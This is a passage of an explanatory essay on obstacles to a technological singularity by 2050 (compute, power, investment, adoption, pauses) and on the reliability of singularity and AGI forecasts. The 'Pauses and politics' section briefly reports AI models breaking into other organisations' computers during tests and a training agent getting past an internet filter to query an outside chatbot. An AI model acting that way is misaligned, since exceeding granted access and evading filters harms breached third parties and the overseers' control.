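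## What could slow the process before 2050?

AI developers will almost certainly have to slow the growth of their compute by the mid-2030s, because electricity or money would otherwise run short. That alone would not rule out a singularity by 2050, since models could keep improving while compute grows more slowly. Slow physical work and slow adoption are bigger obstacles, because the pace test requires technology in general to speed up, not just AI.

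### Power and chips up to 2030

Developers have increased the compute they use to train leading models four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This has required ever larger data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months. Since August 2024, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1, the largest site in September 2024, had as much computing power as 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Meta plans a site equal to 3.7 million H100s for January 2028.

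The total supply of AI chips is growing more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power that manufacturers add each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimates the largest training run that each of four limits would allow by 2030. For comparison, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 calculations to train.

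| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 (calculations) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power for a network of US data centres | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 5,000 to 250,000 times |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Delays within and between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | 150,000 to 5 million times |

The last limit exists because training steps must happen in order, and each step takes some minimum time no matter how many chips share the work.

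Epoch AI concluded that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit reached. Such a run would be 5,000 times as large as the one for Meta's Llama 3.1, which needed 27 megawatts. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower numerical precision to halve the power needed, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, from 135 gigawatts to about 6, roughly the output of six nuclear reactors.

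Construction is keeping up so far. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, tracks 93 data centres that companies are building specifically for AI. Their capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 GW in September 2026 and should reach about 50 GW when they are complete, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). In 2024, Epoch AI expected AI data centres in the United States to reach about 30 GW by 2030.

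Some of the planned data centers will never open. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, developers have proposed far more capacity than the grids can supply. Memory chips, transformers and gas turbines are also scarce. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) puts these bottlenecks at two to six years, which is long enough to delay a particular model but short compared with the time left before 2050. Developers can also bypass the grid by building their own power stations, which Epoch AI thinks they could do within three to five years.

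Data centres still use a small share of the world's electricity. Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and are projected to use about 950 in 2030, or 3 percent of world demand, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA's November outlook raised the 2030 figure to 1,000.

An older forecast shows how much computing's demand for electricity depends on efficiency. Lahoz-Beltra (2014), in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, predicted that the internet would need all the world's electricity by about 2062, making a singularity impossible without new kinds of hardware. He started from a share of 2 percent, equal to 30 nuclear plants, and assumed that stored data doubled every two years, but his totals of 990 plants in 2045 and 1,500 in 2062 add only 30 plants a year. If electricity use had doubled as fast as the data, it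 would have reached 100 percent in the mid-2020s. Data centres used about 1.7 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, largely because each calculation had come to need much less energy.

### Why fivefold growth has to end

Chip efficiency is improving too slowly to sustain fivefold annual growth in training compute for long. Suppose the largest training run needs 6 GW in 2030, and the compute used by the largest runs then grows fivefold a year. Chips have been doing about 1.28 times as much work per watt each year. If that continues, the power needed would grow 5/1.28, or about 3.9-fold, a year and reach about 90 GW in 2032 and 1,400 GW in 2034.

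World electricity use will reach 33,600 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. That is an average of about 3,800 GW, and at the expected growth of 3.6 percent a year it would reach about 4,600 GW in 2035. The training run would need 5,500 GW by then. By 2050, it would need more than 20,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. To keep the run within the world's 2030 electricity supply, chips would have to become about 3.6 times as efficient every year for two decades.

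Money would run out at about the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the chip industry for a few years by taking a larger share of its output. They had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Starting at 20 percent, they would have about 80 percent within five years if they quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth after that would require the world to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that spending would exceed the output of the world economy by about 2035.

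The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Repeating the increase that took about six years after the release of ChatGPT would then take another 20 to 25 years, until about 2050.

AI progress comes from better software as well as more compute. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* considers what would happen if investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. Algorithms would still become three times as efficient each year and hardware 1.4 times, so developers would get ten times as much from their chips every 1.6 years.

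This is probably too optimistic, because research on algorithms also uses compute. If the returns to research are about 1, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, software efficiency can grow only as fast as research effort. With flat budgets, effort might grow 1.4-fold a year as chips improve, and software progress would eventually slow to the same rate. Chips and software together would then improve tenfold about every 3.4 years. Even so, the combined gain between 2030 and 2050 would be about 700,000-fold, compared with a roughly 10,000-fold increase in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If AI did more and more of the research, effort would grow faster, by an amount that depends on the feedback loop.

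### Who will pay?

Spending could stall well before it reaches any physical limit. The hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, spent $416 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and about $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Anthropic's revenue was approaching $45 billion a year in May, though the comparison is rough because the same data centres also run advertising, cloud storage and other companies' software.

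Epoch AI calculates that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70 percent a year, while the cash their businesses generate has grown about 23 percent. On those trends, spending overtook cash generated around the third quarter of 2026. The cash Amazon had left after its investments fell from $26 billion in one twelve-month period to $1.2 billion in the next, according to The Next Web (2026).

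Companies can borrow or sell shares to cover the difference. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet recently raised $85 billion in equity. All five companies remain profitable, but they now depend on investors who could change their minds.

There is little sign yet of weak demand. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30 percent in early 2026, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for the output of AI models is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Anthropic had to tell subscribers that they would reach their usage limits sooner at busy times, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic's spending on compute is nevertheless quadrupling each year, and OpenAI's is tripling, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

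Analysts expect the hyperscalers' spending to level off at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. If they are right, the computing power that the hyperscalers buy each year would grow only as fast as chips become cheaper, or about 30 percent a year. But analysts' recent forecasts have been too low, including one in January of about $485 billion for 2026.

### Toby Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

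In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that extra compute is also becoming less useful. Recent models have improved largely through reinforcement learning and through longer chains of reasoning before they answer. Ord estimates from OpenAI's published charts that giving a model 100 times as much compute while it answers raises its score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 percent. Getting the same gain from reinforcement learning takes about 10,000 times as much training compute.

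Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training at first because it started so small. If it adds 1 percent to the cost of training, doing ten times as much raises the total by only about 9 percent. But once it costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5 (from 2 units to 11). Ord thought in October 2025 that the leading companies were close to this point. He estimates that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would then take a million times the total training compute, which he considers infeasible.

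That leaves longer reasoning, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether time horizons have grown only because companies spend more and more on each task.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, a model needed 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent of a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer model needed 5 million to do the same. Epoch AI also points out that the charts behind Ord's 10,000-fold figure have few data points and no numbers on one axis. It adds that better training algorithms can make reinforcement learning much more efficient. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that METR's time horizons still double about every three months when the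 cost of each task is capped at 1/32 of what a person would charge.

These replies answer Ord's worry about running costs better than his argument about training. Developers still have to find a new source of cheap gains once reinforcement learning has become expensive. They did so before by turning to reinforcement learning, but they may not succeed again.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". The steady growth of public scores on Epoch's index in 2026 is consistent with that forecast, but another two years of growth at the same rate would count against it.

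### Factories, experiments and robots

AI that could do all office work would still need people or robots for physical work. About 4.7 million industrial robots were in use in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, while the world has about 3.6 billion workers. If the number of robots grew by half every year, as solar capacity did in its fastest decade, it would take about 16 years to match the number of workers. Robots would reach that number in the early 2040s if such growth began now, but after 2050 if it began in 2035.

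Robots can work day and night, so fewer might be enough, and they could help build more robots. But most of today's industrial robots repeat a few movements in a fixed place, and the calculation assumes that someone has already designed one that can replace a plumber.

Experiments also take time. A new drug typically spends several years in clinical trials, and a trial that measures survival after five years must last at least five years. AI could choose better drugs to test and run many trials in parallel, which would produce more discoveries per year without making any single trial much shorter. Institutions cause part of the delay. In 2020, companies and regulators had an authorised vaccine only eleven months after the genome of a new coronavirus was published, because they overlapped steps that normally follow one another.

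### Weak links and explosive growth

In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that the tasks hardest to automate could hold back a whole economy. They drew on William Baumol's older observation that industries with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of spending as everything else becomes cheaper.

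Suppose an economy makes one product, and each unit requires ten tasks that each take one worker a day. A hundred workers make ten units a day. If machines take over nine of the tasks at no cost, all hundred workers can move to the tenth, and output rises to 100 units a day. After that, making the machines a thousand times faster does not raise output. If workers become 2 percent more productive at the tenth task each year, the economy grows by 2 percent a year.

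The example holds only if nothing can substitute for the tenth task. Customers might switch to a product that needs less of it, or machines might learn to do half of it, which would double output again. The economists show that growth can continue steadily if machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the tasks that remain. If machines took over every task, growth could speed up without limit in their model.

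Growth could also surge temporarily despite weak links. If machines took over 99 of the 100 tasks in the example, output would rise a hundredfold. Spread over ten years, that would be growth of 58 percent a year, enough to pass the pace test. Whether this happens depends on how fast machines take over tasks, including physical ones, and how few they leave.

Tom Davidson made the case for lasting acceleration in a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* He defines explosive growth as at least 30 percent a year, which would double the world economy every 2.6 years instead of roughly every 23. For most of history, a larger economy could feed more people, who had more ideas, which made the economy larger still. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because companies can use profits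 to build more chips and robots. Doubling the number of machine workers, factories and power stations should roughly double output. New ideas from the extra AI researchers would raise output further, so the next doubling would come sooner.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive economic growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They judged most of the objections unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that nobody could be highly confident of it.

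Both sides largely agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether machines will do every important task or only most of them, and whether land, materials and laws will keep factories from being built as fast as software can plan them. Evidence on AI research cannot settle these questions, because they depend on tasks like nursing, mining and obtaining a building permit.

### Slow adoption

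Even when machines can do a task, people have to start using them for it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish inventing methods from developing useful products and from changing how organisations work, which is slow. Methods can improve very fast without organisations changing any faster, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators want evidence.

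Commercial power stations, for example, opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the economic historian Paul David. Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large motor. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took until the 1920s.

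If AI needed the same forty years, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, its main effects would arrive around 2060. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a gap between coding activity and finished software, which suggests that a similar delay is happening now, even in an industry that adopts new tools eagerly.

Scott Alexander and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that people already adopt AI much faster than they did earlier technologies, often without waiting for their employers. Software also needs no new wiring. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which would be hard to explain if customers needed decades to find a use for its models.

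More importantly, the critics argue that an intelligence explosion needs very little adoption. AI companies can use their own models the day they finish training them. Claude, for example, writes most of Anthropic's code. Slow adoption elsewhere would not stop such a company from building far more capable systems. Those systems might be better at overcoming the obstacles to adoption, though hospitals, courts and planning offices could still refuse to let them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a strong reason to expect the pace test to take longer to meet, but only a weak reason to expect machines to fall short of the capability test.

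### Pauses and politics

Companies and governments could also choose to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI stopped one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

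OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But scores for a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, appeared in November, so the delay to OpenAI's next public model seems to have lasted only weeks.

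On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These commitments do not require either company to train less. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause when its safeguards were inadequate, and it would now keep going if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to the newsletter Transformer. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

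The US government has refused to impose a slowdown. CBS News reported that President Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI but have not agreed to any limit on training.

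Pauses like those of 2026 would cause little delay. If every leading company lost six weeks a year until 2050, the total would be less than three years. The real delay would be shorter, because chips would keep improving and researchers could keep thinking during each pause. An agreement that halved the rate of progress from 2030 to 2040 would cause a five-year delay.

A treaty that capped the size of training runs could delay the process by a decade or more, but the cap would have to become stricter over time. If software efficiency kept tripling every year, then after ten years developers under a fixed cap could train models that would once have needed 59,000 times as much compute. Both the United States and China would also have to enforce the treaty. Under present policies, a delay of one to three years is much more likely, though an AI accident that killed many people could quickly change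 what governments are willing to do.

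## Why do so many forecasts fall near 2050, and how far can they be trusted?

Forecasts near 2050 support one another less than they seem to, because they date different events. Kurzweil gets 2045 by extrapolating the price of computing. Other writers fit accelerating curves to population or economic output and report the year the curve becomes infinite. Survey respondents estimate when machines will be able to do people's work, so their dates are relevant to the capability test but hardly to the pace test. The curves are poor evidence for premise 6, that all of this happens by about 2050. The surveys are better evidence, but rewording the question can shift the answers by half a century.

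### Kurzweil's steps to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil calls his main idea the law of accelerating returns. He argues that technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of each stage to create the next, so progress keeps speeding up. For example, engineers use existing computers to design new ones. His main evidence is a century of data on how much calculation a fixed sum of money could buy. The amount kept growing as engineers moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and the growth rate also rose.

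In *The Singularity Is Near*, he gets from this curve to his dates in four steps:

1. A computer needs about 10^16 calculations per second to do what a human brain does. By around 2020, $1,000 buys that much.
2. Scans of the brain show researchers how to write the software, and a machine matches human intelligence by 2029.
3. Ten billion human brains would together perform about 10^26 calculations per second. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys that much.
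4. The world then spends about $1 trillion a year on computers, which is a billion times $1,000. The machines built in one year are therefore a billion times as powerful as all human brains. Kurzweil sets the singularity at this point, in 2045.

Between the first and third steps, the computing power that $1,000 buys has to grow ten-billionfold in 25 years, doubling about every nine months. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, the same gain takes 68 years. The first step is already late. A $1,599 graphics card that Nvidia released in 2022 performs about 8 × 10^13 standard calculations per second. Per dollar, that is about 1/200 of what Kurzweil expected for 2020, or about 1/25 when counting the less precise arithmetic that AI can use.

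The fourth step also depends on an arbitrary threshold. If Kurzweil had required machines to be a million times as powerful as all human brains instead of a billion times, the singularity would come seven and a half years earlier on his curve. No argument connects either multiple to the moment when prediction fails.

The 2029 date may prove more accurate than the reasoning behind it. Language models can do a lot of human work without a simulated brain and on slower hardware than Kurzweil expected. He repeated the date in 2024, and since 2002 he has had a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, with judges who interview each candidate for two hours. But winning the bet would show only that a machine can converse like a person, not whether the rest of his forecast through 2045 is right.

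Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves, objects that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever. Growth that looks exponential is usually the first part of an S-curve, which slows as it nears a limit. The two are very hard to tell apart early on. Suppose two quantities start at the same size and growth rate. One doubles every year without limit, while the other can never exceed a thousand times its initial size. After five years, the second is only 3 percent behind the first. After ten years, it is about half the size of the first and has almost stopped doubling.

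Kurzweil used a list of milestones that Modis compiled, from the origin of the universe to the internet, as evidence that change is accelerating. Modis thought the same list fitted an S-curve, with the rate of change already near its peak around 2000. Such lists are weak evidence for either view, because people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so the milestones will crowd together near the time the list is made, whenever that is.

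Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but expects a new one to take over before the old one levels off. This has happened four times in his computing data. That is a good reason to expect progress to outlast today's chips, but it does not guarantee that the next technology will arrive on time or improve at the same rate.

### Von Foerster's doomsday

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, calculated that the world's population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. In most species, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food and space. People can communicate and cooperate, however, so the team supposed that a larger human population might become better at keeping itself alive and grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained:

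N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is almost 1, the population roughly doubles each time the number of years left halves. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling should have taken about 34 years and the one after that about 17.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
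| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8.0 |

In the 1970s and 1980s, the formula predicted population more accurately than many demographers did, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), and the actual population fell below its predictions only from about 1993.

Von Foerster's 2026 prediction failed because his formula had no term for how many children people want. In the formula, the annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the predicted date, which gives 1.5 percent in 1960 and 14 percent in 2020. The real rate peaked at 2.1 percent around 1970 and had fallen to about 1 percent by 2020, as families had fewer children. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) reports that the global fertility rate is now slightly less than half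 what it was in 1960. Biology would have stopped the acceleration anyway, because to reach 14 percent, every woman between 15 and 49 would have had to give birth about every 21 months, even if nobody died.

The team presented doomsday as avoidable. They wanted a control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to hold the average family to just over two children. Average family size has since fallen much of the way to that level without such a mechanism.

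Their formula typically missed the data by about 7 percent, and they extended it only 4 percent beyond the period it covered. They gave the date a margin of 5.5 years, but that margin assumes the formula is right and reflects only how precisely the data determine its constants. It does not include the chance that the process behind the formula will change. Even the constants were less certain than they looked. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a formula with a slightly larger exponent and a doomsday around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well.

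### Later curves that end near mid-century

Forty years later, Johansen and Sornette (2001) repeated the exercise in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, using newer population figures, estimates of world output since the year 0, and stock-market indices. They put the critical date at 2052, give or take ten years.

That margin is also too narrow. The simplest curve gave 2078 for population and 2067 or 2068 for American share prices. Johansen and Sornette then added oscillations that speed up towards the critical date. This improved the fit but produced two solutions for population, 2056 and 2079. To get 2052 ± 10, they refitted the population curve to eight versions of the data, each with a few points added or removed, and set aside the one version that gave a clearly different answer. That version ended in 1970, so someone using their method thirty years earlier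 would have reached a different conclusion.

Their fit also implied that the Dow Jones index of American shares would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though they warned readers to be very skeptical of such extrapolations. The Dow first closed above 40,000 in May 2024. To reach 100,000 in 2026, it would have had to rise another 150 percent in about two and a half years.

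Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing since 1970. They argued that real systems never reach infinity, and that friction and limited size smooth out the change as the critical date approaches. They therefore took the slowdown as a sign that humanity had already entered a transition to "a new regime". This makes the theory hard to refute, because both faster and slower growth can be read as support for it. The new regime could also be one of slow growth, the opposite of a technological singularity.

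Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used a more careful method. He modelled world output since 10,000 BCE with a growth rate that depends on the size of the economy and varies at random, so the model produces a range of futures instead of a single curve. Output becomes infinite in almost all of them, with a median date of 2047. Most of the historical figures fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what the model predicted from earlier ones. This fit is too close, because only about a fifth should fall there if the model were right. Either the model allows for too much randomness or the estimates for ancient times are smoother than real history was.

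Roodman did not treat 2047 as a forecast. At the end of his essay for Open Philanthropy, he doubted that he had "gained much perspicacity" from the work. He mainly concluded that any system that grows faster as it gets larger is unstable, so the future could bring explosive growth, an environmental or technological collapse, or some mixture.

Recent history also fits Roodman's model badly. Davidson points out that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. One of Roodman's colleagues offers an explanation in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. When ideas get harder to find, population growth is enough to keep economic growth steady, but growth accelerates only if higher output also leads to more people. If AI restored that loop, as Davidson thinks it could, the date of the acceleration would depend on when machine workers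 arrive, which can't be estimated from 12,000 years of economic history.

A simpler calculation shows why these curves tend to end around the middle of the century. On the most basic hyperbola, with an exponent of exactly 1, the number of years left is 1 divided by the growth rate. The world economy grows by about 3 percent a year, which leaves 33 years. This calculation gives 2053 if done in 2020, but would have given 2023 if done in 1990. As long as growth stays at 3 percent, the predicted date moves a year later every year. Fits to long histories are more complex, but they also depend on the assumption that growth will soon start to accelerate again.

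The curves for population and economic output also aren't independent evidence. People lived close to subsistence for most of history, so scholars estimate ancient output largely from ancient population. A curve fitted to one will therefore resemble a curve fitted to the other.

### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity instead of a date. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he considers an economy in which computers become steadily cheaper and can easily replace labour (an elasticity of substitution above 1). Growth then speeds up, and the early signs should be faster productivity growth, rising investment relative to output, and a growing share of income going to the owners of machines rather than to workers.

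Nordhaus also tested whether demand could cause an acceleration. If consumers moved their spending towards the products whose prices fall fastest, such as computing, the fastest-growing industries would come to dominate the economy. He found little sign of this shift. As Baumol's observation would suggest, much of the money people save on computing goes to services such as housing and health care.

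Most of his tests on American data were negative. A few trends pointed towards a singularity, including a rising share of income for owners of capital, but they were so slow that he put the crossing point around the end of this century or later.

His data end before ChatGPT, so they miss the investment boom since 2022. They also describe a whole economy, so an intelligence explosion could begin inside a few companies without showing up in national statistics. The tests are therefore more useful for the pace test. Economists can repeat them each year with new figures, which is an advantage over a curve that can't be proved wrong until its final date.

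### When forecasters expect AGI

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when they expect "high-level machine intelligence". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is stricter than the definition of AGI used here because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption.

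The year by which they see a 50 percent chance has moved much closer, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. In the newest survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, it was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares predictions with what later happens, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, has two questions with detailed lists of what a system must do. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's own view from July, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui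 mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October poll of researchers by the news site Cybernews.

| Forecast | What must happen | Who answered, and when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation (date assumes this happens before 2100) | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same | Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 2047 |
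| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,778 researchers, October 2023 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 survey | Same | 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system passes a long Turing test, assembles a model car, and does well at exams and programming | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Cybernews | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | 103 researchers, October 2026 | 2029 to 2031 (calculated) |
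| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, a school exam and a language test, and learns an old video game | About 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | AI is smarter than people | The project's own team, July 2026 | "Probably" within 1 to 10 years |

Most of the newest median forecasts for AGI fall well before 2050. The 2050 median remains mainly among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, and it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80 percent, so the two answers together imply a chance of roughly 40 percent by 2050.

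Forecasts differ largely because some define AGI more strictly than others. A system could pass every part of the weaker Metaculus question and still be unable to do most jobs. The institute's experts have to imagine a system that outperforms very good lawyers, managers and scientists at everything they do. In the Cybernews poll, 22 percent of respondents thought that AGI already existed, a view that would be almost impossible to defend under the institute's definition.

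### From AGI to a singularity

None of these dates is a forecast of a technological singularity, because a slow take-off could follow AGI.

AI Impacts has also asked about the argument that a feedback loop would come next, in which AI does nearly all research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in less than five years. This comes close to the pace test. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that, since 2016, a small majority of respondents have said the argument is at least about as likely as not to be broadly correct. Many of them chose the middle answer, "about even chance", so the result shows wide uncertainty more than agreement.

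Researchers have also estimated what would happen once high-level machine intelligence exists. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example tenfold, within two years of that point, and an 80 percent chance within thirty years. For machines vastly better than people at every profession, the median chances were 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within thirty. Researchers surveyed in 2012 and 2013 likewise expected superintelligence within about thirty years of human-level machines, according to Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). So most researchers expect progress to accelerate eventually, but few expect a take-off lasting only a few years.

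Combining these answers gives a rough probability for premise 6. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. If the chance of its arrival rises evenly between those years, and the chance of a tenfold acceleration rises evenly from 20 percent two years after it arrives to 80 percent after thirty, the chance of such an acceleration by 2050 is about one in four. Using the earlier dates from the 2024 survey would raise this somewhat. The figure mixes medians from different people and years, so it is only a guide to what the surveys imply, but it is much lower than the dates in the table might suggest.

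The estimate also assumes that acceleration starts only after machines can do every task. AI research could speed up earlier, because it happens mostly on computers and programs can check many of its results. For these reasons, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that people should take seriously the possibility that AI research will be fully automated within the next few years. In the Cybernews poll, 26 percent of researchers thought that AI could already improve itself with little human help, and another 21 percent expected this within two years. Those answers make an early intelligence explosion seem more likely, but the rest of technology might not keep up.

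### How wording and samples move the date

AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when it will be possible to automate every occupation fully. In the 2024 survey, the dates for a 50 percent chance were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

Both questions are about what is possible, not how soon employers will adopt it. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, yet it is 56 years later. Perhaps people asked about "every task" think of the tasks computers already do, while people asked about occupations picture a nurse or a judge. AI Impacts doesn't know the reason. Whatever the reason, at least one of the two averages must be a poor guide to what researchers would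 believe if they considered both questions together.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Asking for the chance by a given year, such as 2045, tends to produce later dates than asking for the year by which the chance reaches 50 percent. AI Impacts asks part of its sample each way and combines the results, which reduces the effect on the published median but does not show which answers reflect what people really expect.

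Different groups of researchers also disagree. In the 2016 survey, Asian respondents expected high-level machine intelligence in about 30 years and North Americans in about 74. The median forecast in Müller and Bostrom's survey was 2040, but Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment (2017)* points out that only 29 of their 170 respondents came from the group of leading AI researchers. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI, and people who work on AGI probably think it is closer than others do. The AI and robotics experts in Walsh's own survey gave dates in the 2060s, while non-experts gave 2039.

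AI Impacts avoids the worst of this problem by inviting everyone who has recently published at certain conferences or journals. About 10 percent of those it contacted for the 2024 survey replied. In the previous survey, it found that most groups replied at similar rates, which makes a strong bias less likely. But the leading AI companies publish less than they used to, so their researchers, who know the most about unreleased models, are probably underrepresented. Those researchers may also have financial reasons to believe that AGI is close.

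Small samples add noise to survey forecasts. A 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016. Their combined median moved from 2062 to 2076, but so few took part that the change could easily have been due to chance.

Respondents to the newest large survey answered in December 2024, before most of the advances in programming and computer use that earlier sections describe. If AI Impacts had asked them again in late 2026, they would probably have given an earlier date, as respondents did in each of the last three rounds.

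### Forecasters' records

Researchers have often been too optimistic about AGI. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Good's date of 2000 and Goertzel's of 2014 have also passed. Larger groups were sometimes more cautious. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a 1973 survey in which most respondents thought roughly human-level machine intelligence would take at least 50 years, which has not proved wrong.

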